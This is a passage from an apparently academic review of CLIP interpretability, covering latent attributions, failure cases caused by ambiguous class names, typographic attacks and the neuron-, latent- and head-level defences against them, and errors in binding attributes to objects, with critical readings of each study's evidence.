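$$R_j(k) = s_k - s_k\big|_{a_j=0} \;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}$$

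If the constant that the layer normalisation adds is negligible, the right-hand side works out as

$$R_j(k) \approx m_j\left[\,q_j\cdot t_k - (q_j\cdot \hat z)\, s_k\right]$$

Here $\hat z$ is the image embedding scaled to length one, and $m_j$ is the latent's activation multiplied by factors for its size relative to the whole. The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score. The second is a correction, needed because cosine similarity ignores length.

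Suppose $m_j$ is 0.2, $q_j\cdot\hat z$ is 0.5 and the image scores 0.26 for "crane". The correction is 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13. A latent with a Logit Lens score of 0.40 gets an attribution of 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.13) = 0.054, while one with a Logit Lens score of 0.10 gets 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.13) = −0.006. The second latent's positive Logit Lens score suggests that it supports "crane", but removing it would slightly raise the image's score because the latent lengthens the embedding more than it improves the match.

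Under this formula, the attributions do not divide the score among the latents. Multiplying $x$ by any positive factor leaves the score unchanged, so the attributions of all the terms in $x$, including $b$ and $\varepsilon$, add up to zero. They are good for ranking latents. At this layer, they save only a little compute over calculating the exact effect of removing each of the 64 active latents, because so little of the network is left to run.

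### Deleting and restoring latents

To test whether the ranking picks out the latents that drive the score, Dreyer and colleagues measured how similar each image was to the name of its own class, using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero one after another, so a better ranking makes the similarity fall faster. In the insertion test, they started with every latent at zero and restored them in order of rank, so a good ranking brings the similarity back quickly. They ran the deletion test twice, once with a ranking for each image and once with an average ranking for each class.

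Dreyer and colleagues compared activation times gradient with the Logit Lens alone, activation times the Logit Lens, activation alone, a random order, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between zero and the actual activation. Gradient-based rankings did best overall and the random order did worst. The main text reports that activation times gradient did best throughout, but the appendix results are less clear-cut. Activation times the Logit Lens does about as well as activation times gradient for deletion and often worse for insertion, while Integrated Gradients is generally ahead once many latents have been removed. For deletion, most of the gain over the plain Logit Lens seems to come from including the activation, and the correction adds little.

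Activation alone was a poor predictor of a latent's contribution to the score. In the two largest encoders, the most active latent sometimes contributed nothing or even lowered the score. This is a reason for caution about the clip art and the watermarks, because Dreyer and colleagues selected them by activation.

Rankings that use averages over images became much worse when Dreyer and colleagues computed the averages from 500 random images instead of images of the class. The Logit Lens, which needs no images, then did best.

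The test measures only the similarity to the correct class. It supports using the attributions to explain why a picture of a zebra matches "zebra", but it includes no misclassifications, so it doesn't show whether the attributions can explain errors.

### More relevant than usual

To find failures, Dreyer and colleagues compared a latent's relevance on a suspicious image with its usual relevance for the class. They used ViT-B/16 and every fifth image of ImageNet's training set. For each class, they computed the attribution of every latent on about 200 images of that class and recorded the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Then they turned to images of other classes that nevertheless scored highly for this one, which meant a score above the class's own mean minus 1.5 standard deviations. On these images they flagged a latent if

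$$\frac{R_j(k)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

and if it had at least ten non-zero activations. Finally, they inspected the flagged latents by hand.

In an invented example, a latent for construction machinery has a mean relevance of 0.001 for "crane" on photographs of birds, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On a photograph of a building site, its relevance is 0.030, which is 14.5 standard deviations above the mean. A latent for long, thin shapes has a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.010, and its relevance on the same photograph is 0.040. The shape latent contributes more to the score than the machinery latent, but the rule excludes it because it is only one standard deviation above its mean. This is sensible if the aim is to find what is unusual about the image.

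The rule tends to miss shortcuts that are common within a class. If most photographs of a water bird include water, a latent for water has high mean relevance for that class, and a picture of an empty lake will not stand out. For this reason, the rule could easily miss the background errors that Agarwal and colleagues counted.

The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. In a normal distribution, about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. But relevance is far from normally distributed, because most latents are inactive on most images, so their relevance is usually zero with a few large exceptions. Dreyer and colleagues argue that, by the central limit theorem, a large enough sample removes the need for a normal distribution. But that theorem concerns averages of many values, and the threshold is applied to single images. The results therefore depend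 heavily on the inspection by hand, and it would be useful to know how many flagged latents were rejected at that stage.

### Four groups of failures

The search yielded more than 220 cases, each consisting of a class name, a flagged latent and a set of high-scoring images on which that latent is strongly active. Dreyer and colleagues list 76 words with several meanings, 78 compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 57 spurious visual cues (features that appear with a class but are not part of it) and 21 cases of text in the image, which needs a separate section.

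Two thirds of the cases stem from the wording of a class name. Ge and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis by examining misclassified images, without looking inside the encoder. The counts do not show how often each kind of error occurs, because a case may cover a few photographs or many.

It is unclear how many spurious cues the search found. Dreyer and colleagues also used 50 artefacts that earlier work had found in ImageNet for their evaluation, and the 57 spurious cues may include these. If so, the search itself found only seven spurious cues and 182 cases in all, which is hard to reconcile with "over 220".

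### A high score is not yet an error

The relevance of a flagged latent relates only to the score for "crane", not to the score gap. The search looked for high "crane" scores without checking which class scored highest. A photograph of a building site might score 0.27 for "crane" and 0.29 for its correct class, so it would count as a failure in the search even though the classifier labels it correctly.

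The same subtraction as for neurons extends the attribution to the score gap:

$$R_j(w)-R_j(c) \approx m_j\left[\,q_j\cdot(t_w-t_c) - (q_j\cdot\hat z)(s_w-s_c)\right]$$

The correction now contains the gap. If the gap is 0.01, the correction cannot exceed 0.01, compared with a correction of 0.13 in the earlier example. It therefore matters very little for close errors, and $m_j$ times the difference between two Logit Lens scores would work almost as well.

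The formula also limits what any image-side explanation can achieve. If a class list contained both the bird and the machine under the name "crane", their text embeddings would be identical, so $t_w - t_c$ and every latent's share of the gap would be zero. Only a tie-break would decide between the two classes, and no unit in the image encoder could explain the choice.

Dreyer and colleagues measured how serious the failures are with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher for the class name than a randomly chosen distractor does. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 chance. They computed one AUROC using images from the failure cases as distractors and another using unrelated ImageNet images as distractors.

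The AUROC measures how well the scores for one class name separate two groups of images, but a classifier labels each image by comparing its scores across class names. Suppose that every photograph of a bird scores 0.28 for "crane" and every photograph of a building site scores 0.25. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but CLIP still misclassifies the building sites if their correct name scores 0.24. The AUROC can therefore improve without any errors being corrected, and the size of the improvement doesn't show how many were.

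### Longer names and larger encoders

Dreyer and colleagues varied the text in two ways. They put the class name into templates such as "an image of a object", and replaced the short name with the full ImageNet class name, including the terms after the first comma. The table gives the change in AUROC against the distractors from the failure cases, with standard errors.

| Kind of failure | Templates | Longer description | Both |
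|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 0.020 ± 0.032 | 0.135 ± 0.028 | 0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | 0.063 ± 0.033 | 0.068 ± 0.038 | 0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious visual cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

A longer description helps most with ambiguous words. The gain of 0.135 means that the real member of the class scores higher than the distractor in about 13 or 14 more of every 100 random pairs. Compound nouns gain less than half as much, perhaps because a longer text still contains the misleading part of the name. Neither longer descriptions nor templates make any difference for spurious cues. Templates on their own seem to help only against text in images, and that gain is barely twice its standard error.

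Larger encoders separated the images better in both comparisons, but the same kinds of failure persisted. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because ViT-H/14, the largest encoder, was trained on a different collection of images from ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. ViT-B/16 was also at a disadvantage because Dreyer and colleagues chose the distractors for their high scores with that encoder.

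### Waffles, bridges and spoons

A search through existing photographs can only find failures that somebody has photographed. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, generated new images instead. They paired a zero-shot CLIP classifier with ConvNeXt-B, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet's labels, and looked for an image $I$ that maximises

$$p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid I) - p_{\text{ConvNeXt}}(y \mid I)$$

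for a given class $y$. The images came from Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns random noise into a picture under the guidance of a text. In the version they used, the noise and the text vectors completely determine the picture. A program can therefore follow the gradient from the two probabilities back to these inputs and adjust them. It starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" plus the class name and makes 15 adjustments, so nobody has to guess in advance what might fool CLIP.

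The program produced images of waffles for "waffle iron", stone bridges for "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables for "wooden spoon". For "space bar", it produced the words "space bar" in front of outer space. CLIP, but not ConvNeXt-B, gave all of these images a high probability for the class. Augustin and colleagues found much the same images when they replaced ConvNeXt-B with a Vision Transformer, which suggests that the errors come from CLIP and do not depend on the classifier it is compared with.

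Generated images can be peculiar in ways that photographs are not, so Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of images from the internet, for real images that caused the same errors. Using queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", they found many for "wooden spoon" and "steel arch bridge", but only a few for "space bar". ConvNeXt-B also misclassified some photographs of waffles as waffle irons, probably because ImageNet's pictures of waffle irons often contain waffles. The search shows that the errors occur on real photographs, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the search tool ranks images by CLIP similarity and the researchers were looking for confirming cases.

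The bridges are the most useful example because ImageNet has a correct class for them. CLIP classified seven of the 50 "viaduct" images in the validation set (14%) as "steel arch bridge", ranking a wrong class above the right one. ImageNet has no class for waffles, so "waffle iron" may be the best available label for a picture of one.

Augustin and colleagues then used the generator, Stable Diffusion, to edit images of misclassified bridges until CLIP classified them as viaducts, with a penalty for changes to the background. The edits altered the shape of the arches, so Augustin and colleagues conclude that CLIP separates the two classes by this shape instead of by the material. But part of the change may come from the generator, because the editing starts by replacing the old class name with "viaduct" in the prompt, which Stable Diffusion encodes with a CLIP text encoder.

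This analysis does not examine any CLIP neurons or latents, and the neurons that Augustin and colleagues visualised belong to other networks. The two approaches would combine well. For the seven viaducts, one could compute each latent's share of the gap between "steel arch bridge" and "viaduct", remove the latents with the largest shares, and count how many answers become correct.

### Which encoder is at fault?

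Augustin and colleagues suspect that the text embeddings are at fault, because each misleading image matches the parts of a class name but not the name as a whole. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, offer a way to compare the two encoders. They describe what each encoder contributes to a prediction using the same pool of 4,229 short texts, such as "can be hung from a tree", which GPT-3.5 wrote for the ImageNet classes.

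For the image encoder, a program finds the most prominent patches and groups them into about five object parts. It marks each part in the picture, for instance with a red circle, and looks up the texts that best match the marked picture. Another step prevents all the parts from receiving the same text. For the text encoder, the program takes the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the predicted class name. If a long snout appears in the texts for both encoders, both have contributed that concept.

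In one example from Sammani and Deligiannis, the predicted class is a rattlesnake. The text encoder's list describes the animal well, but only one of the texts shared by both lists does, so they regard the image encoder as the weaker one here. For a moped, the shared texts are too general to single out the class. Such lists could also help explain an error. If the text encoder's list for the bird class "crane" were full of hooks and steel towers, the ambiguous name would be the likely cause.

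Across 13 CLIP models, Sammani and Deligiannis measured the overlap as the mutual information of the two lists and tracked how it fell as they removed the image side's texts in order of importance. Among Vision Transformers, models with a larger area under this curve were more accurate. The mutual information is hard to interpret, because under the definitions in their appendix, more agreement lowers the value. Two lists of ten texts with one text in common get log 10 + log 10 − log 1 = log 100, while two identical lists get only log 10. The last line of the derivation has a plus sign where this calculation has a minus, which would reverse the order. It is therefore not clear which quantity the reported figures represent, and the lists themselves are more informative.

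The lists do not cleanly separate the image encoder from the text encoder, because the program describes the image side by matching pictures with texts that CLIP's text encoder has embedded. A poor description of the rattlesnake may therefore come from the text encoder. The lists can also agree when the classification is wrong. If CLIP assigns a photo of a building site to the bird class "crane", both lists may well include steel towers and overlap closely. Sammani and Deligiannis did not test ambiguous names or analyse misclassified images as a group.

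They raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 67.93% to 70.28% by giving the classifier additional texts, which they extracted from pictures of neighbouring classes, without changing the image encoder. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they took these pictures from the validation set on which they also measured accuracy, and they left out the new texts for classes where those texts introduced noise.

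As a baseline, Dreyer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, using ImageNet's labels instead of class names. The image encoder is the same, so anything these classifiers do better than the zero-shot classifier must be due to their weights.

When the class name was ambiguous or the image contained text, the trained classifiers were much better than the zero-shot ones at telling real members of a class from distractors. The image embedding therefore contained the information needed to tell a bird from a building site, but the text vector for "crane" did not separate them. The trained classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labels which kind of crane was meant. The comparison is still convincing evidence that the errors in these cases come from the text side, and arguably from the choice of class name.

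On images with spurious visual cues, by contrast, classifying with the class names worked better than using the trained classifiers. The choice of cues may partly explain this, since at least 50 were known ImageNet artefacts and the trained classifiers had learned from ImageNet. But the longer descriptions didn't help in these cases either, which makes ambiguous wording a less likely cause. In a separate experiment on skin lesions, a linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings also learned to rely on a reddish tint in the photographs.

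## Written words in images

If somebody sticks a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. In a typographic error like this one, a word visible in the image shifts the classification towards that word. Researchers call it a typographic attack when someone adds the word on purpose, but the automatic search by Dreyer and colleagues also found such errors in ordinary ImageNet photographs. These errors are convenient to study because a researcher can add or remove the word without changing the rest of the image.

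### Multimodal neurons

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI reported early evidence in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, they found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. They report that one is active on pictures of Spider-Man and on the word "spider", and that others respond to particular public figures. The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience, where researchers had described cells in the human brain with a similar property.

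Suppose a neuron responds both to iPods and to the word "iPod", and adds roughly the same vector to the image embedding in either case. If the word appears in a photograph of an apple, it raises the score for "iPod", and the model misclassifies the apple if that score exceeds the score for "apple". Goh and colleagues found that photographs of handwritten words were often enough to make the model misclassify an image.

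"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also reports that images of text often control the activations of CLIP's neurons. This connects the neurons to typographic attacks, in which a written label on an object, such as an apple, makes CLIP misclassify it. Multimodal neurons are therefore plausible causes of these errors, but a neuron's activation doesn't measure how much it contributes to the gap between the wrong class's score and the correct one's. To test whether a neuron causes the error, a researcher would have to remove it and check whether CLIP then classifies the labelled apple correctly.

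Goh and colleagues confirmed that the attacks work on both the zero-shot classifier and linear probes, the kind of trained classifier that Dreyer and colleagues used as a baseline. Linear probes do not use the text encoder, so the word's influence must already be present in the image encoder's output. The class vectors still matter, since the method Defense-Prefix prevents many of the errors by changing only the text side, inserting a learned token before each class name.

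### Two ways to correct the answer

Suppose a researcher changes a few units in the image encoder and CLIP then classifies the labelled apple correctly. The written word may have activated those units, which then raised the score for "iPod" relative to "apple". But the change may also have removed the word's influence in another way, as covering the label with tape would. In that case, the units need not have had anything to do with the word before the change, and they may have contributed nothing to the score gap.

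The corrected answer looks the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how the researchers found the units, what the units do without intervention, and exactly what the intervention destroys.

### Register neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, started from a different problem, which is that many Vision Transformers produce a few patches whose vectors in the residual stream are far longer than those of other patches. These outliers tend to appear in uniform areas such as a plain background. They attract a lot of attention from the class token, and they hold information about the whole image but lose information about their own part of it. Earlier researchers had retrained the network with extra positions, called registers, that could take over this role. Jiang and colleagues looked for the neurons that create the outliers,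 and named them register neurons.

In a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the outliers appear after the MLP block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer have consistently high activations on them. To find register neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues mark as outliers all positions whose vectors exceed a fixed length. They then compute each neuron's average activation at those positions over $M$ images:

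$$A_n=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_n(I_i,p)$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of outlier positions in image $I_i$, and $a_n(I_i,p)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $p$. For this encoder, they kept the ten neurons with the highest averages in layers up to layer 5.

Jiang and colleagues used these neurons to move the outliers. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to positions they had chosen and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outliers then formed at those positions. Doing the same with random neurons did not work, even when they gave those neurons the high activations of the register neurons.

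An outlier patch loses its local content, so moving outliers onto a word should erase the word. Jiang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's CLIP on RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 images in which text covers part of an object. They used a text-recognition program to find the largest area of text in each image, then used the register neurons to move the outliers there. For comparison, they painted over the same area with its average colour.

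| | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 50.5% |
| Text area painted over | 7.6% |
| Outliers moved to the text area | 7.5% |

The last two rows differ by about one image. Jiang and colleagues point out that their edit changes roughly 0.02% of all neurons, whereas painting over the text covers about 10% of the image. In a twelve-layer encoder with 3,072 neurons per MLP block, 0.02% would be about seven neurons. It is remarkable that so few are enough, but the percentages are not really comparable, because the edit wipes out the same patches that the paint covers.

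This is a clear example of removing the word's influence in another way. The text-recognition program finds the word. The register neurons normally become active on blank background, and Jiang and colleagues describe their role as independent of the image, so nobody could discover it by matching activations to image features. There is no reason to expect these neurons to rank near the top by share of the score gap. Setting them to zero would not fix the error either, because it eliminates the outliers altogether. When Jiang and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%.

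The result does say something about where the word is. If much of the information about it had already spread from the text's patches to the class token or to other patches, erasing those patches halfway through the encoder would have come too late, and painting over the pixels would have worked better. It didn't. So the search for units that carry the word into the final embedding should probably concentrate on what happens after the outliers form. (This assumes that they form at a similar depth in OpenAI's model.)

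Jiang and colleagues compared each image with only two names, the real one and the written one. An image could lose much of its content and still match "apple" better than "iPod". The 7.5% success rate therefore shows that the word has lost its influence, but it is weaker evidence that the object has remained intact.

### Suppressing latents that respond to text

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for latents that respond to written words. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and, for typographic errors, used the latents of the last layer. They compared images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet with copies that had a word written on them, and selected each latent whose average activation was more than 1 higher on the copies. They then added every latent whose direction had a cosine similarity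 above 0.2 with that of a selected one. They set the resulting 495 of 49,152 latents (about 1%) to zero.

They tested the edit on RTA-100 and two small sets of photos of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes, Disentangling (171 images) and PAINT (110 images). The table shows the percentage of objects that CLIP classified correctly.

| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 66 | 63 | 54 |
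| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| 495 latents set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points. The abstract claims state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks, but on its own the SAE edit beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, or about one photograph. The 25-point gain over unchanged CLIP on Disentangling, about 43 photographs, is much more convincing. Combining the two methods helps further on that set, perhaps because the SAE edit weakens the word in the image embedding and Defense-Prefix makes the class vectors less sensitive to it.

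The evidence here favours the claim that the latents, at least as a group, carry the written word. They came from a comparison in which only the text differed, so they respond to text. As with the latents of Dreyer and colleagues, no later block could compensate for the removal of these latents. Apart from the effects of the final normalisation, removing them can therefore reverse a comparison between "iPod" and "apple" only if together they contributed positively to the score gap.

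This doesn't show which latents in the group matter. The rule favours latents that respond to text in general. If the added texts were spread evenly over 100 words, a latent for one of those words would need an average activation of 100 on its own word to raise its overall average by 1. A latent for "there is writing here" would need an average activation of only 1. But that latent might raise all class scores about equally and so contribute nothing to the error. The second step could still add latents for single words, because they are similar to others in the group.

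A control with 495 random latents would help rule out the possibility that any edit of this size changes the balance between object and text. Joseph and colleagues report random controls for their two other tasks, in which they suppress hair colour to improve gender classification and backgrounds to improve bird classification. Removing random latents hardly changed accuracy in most cases on those tasks. They report no random control for the typographic task.

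### How many latents can be steered

Joseph and colleagues also counted how many latents have a precise effect on CLIP's answers. They set a latent's activation to 150 on every patch, far above normal values, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 words changed. A latent's steerability is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. It is close to 1 if the latent shifts nearly all the probability to one word, and about $10\times 0.1^2=0.1$ if the latent spreads it evenly over ten words. The threshold for counting a latent as steerable is also 0.1.

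Of the 12,000 latents sampled in layer 11, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Joseph and colleagues put the proportion at 10 to 15% for CLIP's deeper layers in general. The measure does not depend on meaning, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would also count as steerable.

They found that similar proportions of neurons and latents were steerable, but in samples of a quarter of each, the latents reached about 550 words and the neurons only about 50. The neurons in this comparison appear to be the 768 channels of the residual stream. If so, the sample contained 64 times as many latents as neurons, but the latents reached only about eleven times as many words.

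These results don't establish how much the steerable latents contribute to typographic errors. Researchers can show what a latent is capable of by forcing its activation to 150, but the errors depend on its effect at its normal activation. Joseph and colleagues don't report how many of the 495 suppressed latents are steerable.

### Finding text heads without class labels

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads as its units. Liu and colleagues trained a transcoder for each attention block in the last fifth of the encoder. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a block's output instead of reconstructing its input. Each latent draws on only one head, so every head has its own set of latents. They used these latents to rank the heads in two ways.

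The Clarity Score needs nothing except unlabelled images. For each latent $c$, the program collects the $N$ images that activate it most and averages the similarity of their CLIP embeddings $z_i$ over all pairs:

$$CS(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

A latent for Siamese cats gets a high score because the images it responds to look alike. A latent for text responds to watermarks, product labels, book covers and engraved plaques, which have little else in common, so its score is low. Each head gets the average score of its latents, and Liu and colleagues select the heads whose score is more than one standard deviation below their layer's mean.

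A polysemantic latent also has a mixed set of images, so a low score could have other causes. Liu and colleagues therefore suppressed each head alone and measured how much accuracy this restored on images with added text. They then compared the ranking of heads by restored accuracy with the ranking by score. The rank correlation was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in the larger ViT-H/14.

The second ranking, the Text Attribution Score, uses images that the researchers have shrunk slightly to make room for a word along one edge. The program therefore knows which patches contain text. Let $a_i$ be the class token's attention to patch $i$, and $g_i$ the amount by which that patch would activate the latent if it received all the attention. The latent's input is then $b=\sum_i a_i g_i$. Its gradient with respect to the attention score of patch $i$, before the scores become weights, is

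$$a_i\,(g_i-b)$$

A patch gets a positive value if more attention to it would strengthen the latent. The program drops the negative values, averages the rest separately over text and non-text patches, and divides the text average by the sum of both averages.

For example, a hypothetical head might attend to one text patch with weight 0.4 and to two other patches with weight 0.3 each. The patches' values of $g$ are 1, 0.8 and 0, in that order. Then $b$ is 0.64, and the three gradients are 0.144, 0.048 and −0.192. The text average is 0.144 and the other average is 0.024, so the score is about 0.86, which means the latent depends mostly on the text.

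Liu and colleagues make the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads, so no information from the patches reaches it through them. They tested this on five OpenCLIP encoders, using the same three sets as before and a fourth, Text-D, in which an image editor had added neon signs, speech balloons and other lettering to ImageNet pictures. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for heads selected by Clarity Score. The last column is for a gated version that suppresses a head only on some images.

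| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Text-D | Clean images | Clean images, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +9.7 | +40.0 | +8.2 | +18.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | +11.6 | +23.8 | +6.4 | +14.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | +21.8 | +46.9 | +25.5 | +23.3 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| ViT-g/14 | +17.0 | +32.5 | +18.2 | +18.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +13.8 | +40.6 | +20.9 | +12.8 | −3.3 | −0.4 |

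Accuracy under attack rises for every combination of encoder and dataset, though the gain for ViT-L/14 on PAINT could be chance. According to the abstract, accuracy on ordinary images falls by up to 1%. This is correct as an average over the five encoders, but the largest encoder loses 3.3 points. Selecting heads by Text Attribution Score lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 0 to 0.7 points, depending on the encoder, and raises it on RTA-100 by 12.3 to 22.2 points.

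The gated version measures the length of each selected head's contribution to the class token and suppresses the head only if that length is unusually large compared with text-free images. This nearly eliminates the downside but also removes some of the protection. For ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, the gain drops from 46.9 to 38.1 points. The gated version still needs labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its threshold by accuracy on attacked images.

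As a control, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each encoder, each set as large as the one chosen by Clarity Score. Depending on the encoder, suppressing a random set changed accuracy on images with text by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. Suppressing the selected heads worked better than suppressing the best random set on every encoder, but on ViT-bigG/14 the difference was small, with 12.8 points restored against 12.6. Suppressing some late heads can evidently help even when they were not chosen for their response to text.

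Liu and colleagues suggest that suppressing SAE latents, as Joseph and colleagues did, performs at best about as well as Defense-Prefix. This is a guess, because they did not run that method and its published results come from ViT-B/32, which is not one of their five encoders.

### Do these heads carry the word?

There is direct evidence that latents in the late layers respond to particular words. Liu and colleagues wrote words from a list of 100 on their images. For 69% of the latents that responded to text in the last layer of ViT-B/16, at least five of the top ten images had the same word. In the late layers of ViT-H/14, the figure was between 49% and 78%. With 100 possible words, such repetition would be very unlikely if the latents responded only to the presence of text.

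Scrambled letters produced almost the same Text Attribution ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). Heads with high scores therefore respond to the form of writing, whether or not it can be read. In ViT-B/16, the score may not be specific to writing at all. When a plain or blank border replaced the words, the ranking predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as before, which suggests that some of these heads respond to anything along the edge. In ViT-H/14, borders without writing made the ranking nearly useless, which is stronger evidence that some heads respond specifically to text.

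The intervention is also broad because it blocks all patches, including those that show the object, so part of the gain could come from removing other information that favoured the wrong class. The small losses on clean images suggest that the heads contribute little to recognising ordinary objects. But ImageNet hardly tests whether CLIP can still use text when it should, for example to tell one brand of bottle from another, and Liu and colleagues leave measuring that loss to future work.

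Together, their results support the claim that these heads carry written words to the class token, though the evidence is stronger for the group than for any single head. A more direct test would be to record the selected heads' outputs while CLIP processes a picture of a cat with "goose" written on it, then insert those outputs while CLIP processes the same picture without the word. If the answer changes from "cat" to "goose", and to "boar" when the recorded picture had "boar" written on it, then the heads carry the identity of the word. If the answer stays "cat", the heads may be necessary for the error without carrying enough information about the word to produce it.

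## Attributes assigned to the wrong object

A picture shows a red square next to a blue circle. If CLIP has to choose between the captions "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle", it does little better than guessing. This is called a binding error, because the encoder detects the colours and shapes but cannot tell which colour belongs to which shape. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP this choice on three sets of computer-generated pictures, and it chose the right caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time.

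One explanation is that these errors come from neurons that respond to several features at once. Another is that they come from the space that images and texts share, and that even perfect neurons could not prevent them.

### What the right answer requires

The two captions act as class names, so the arithmetic of the score gap applies. Let image 1 be the picture above and image 2 its mirror case, a blue square and a red circle. Their embeddings, scaled to length one, are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the matching captions have the embeddings $t_1$ and $t_2$. CLIP gets both pictures right only if $z_1\cdot(t_1-t_2)$ is positive and $z_2\cdot(t_1-t_2)$ is negative. Subtracting the second from the first gives

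$$(z_1-z_2)\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0$$

The two images must therefore have different embeddings, and the difference must point in roughly the same direction as the difference between the captions. A neuron that contributes the same vector to both images adds nothing to this difference and can only push both images towards the same caption.

This is a problem for the first explanation. Suppose a neuron responds to red and to squares, and the two responses add up. Both pictures contain something red and a square, so the neuron is equally active on both and carries no information about which color belongs to which shape. The same is true of a neuron that responds only to red, so an encoder with separate neurons for red, blue, square and circle would make the same errors. A neuron that responds to both features would even help if it were more active for a red square than for a blue square next to something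 red.

### Ranking neurons by entropy

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for neurons with mixed responses in CLIP's ViT-L/14. They made 500 images, each with one to five simple objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions (16 features in total). They recorded the 1,024 outputs of the MLP block in each of the 24 layers, 24,576 in total. The block adds these outputs to the residual stream, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues studied the neurons after the non-linearity.

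For each of these neurons, the program takes the 30 images with the highest activations and counts how often each feature occurs in them. Dividing the count $o_i$ of feature $i$ by the sum of all 16 counts gives the neuron's affinity $a_i$ for that feature. The program then computes the Shannon entropy

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i\log a_i$$

and sorts the neurons from lowest to highest. The entropy is low if a few features account for most of the counts, and high if the counts are evenly spread.

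Some invented neurons show what the ranking favours. Assume that each of a neuron's top images contains a single object and that all features the neuron ignores are evenly spread:

| The neuron responds to | Entropy (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| red circles in the centre | 1.10 |
| anything red | 2.17 |
| circles and squares of any colour | 2.46 |
| nothing in particular | 2.77 |

Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so a neuron that responds to one specific combination of these has lower entropy than a neuron that responds to one feature. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that a neuron represents a single feature. Crowded images also raise the entropy because they contain more features, so the ranking favours neurons whose top images mostly show a single object. This partly explains the pattern that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues observed in low-entropy neurons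 and took as strong evidence of specialisation.

Several low-entropy neurons responded to more than one feature. Neuron 563 in layer 16 responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink. Its activation was high around such objects and low throughout an image that contained only a triangle. Neuron 447 in layer 22 responded most to circles, pentagons and the middle position, and neuron 466 in layer 18 to pink and black. High-entropy neurons showed no clear pattern, perhaps because the toy images lack the features they respond to.

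The activation maps are fairly convincing evidence that neuron 563 has mixed responses, which Gandelsman and colleagues had found in CLIP using text descriptions. It is less clear how common such neurons are. With 24,576 candidates and only 30 images for each, some will have uneven counts by chance. Repeating the ranking with the images' feature labels shuffled would show how many.

### Does the overlap cause errors?

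Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then tried to connect the overlap to CLIP's output. For each pair of features, they added up the following quantity over the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy:

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_n \frac{a^{(n)}_{f_1}+a^{(n)}_{f_2}}{\sum_j a^{(n)}_{f_j}}$$

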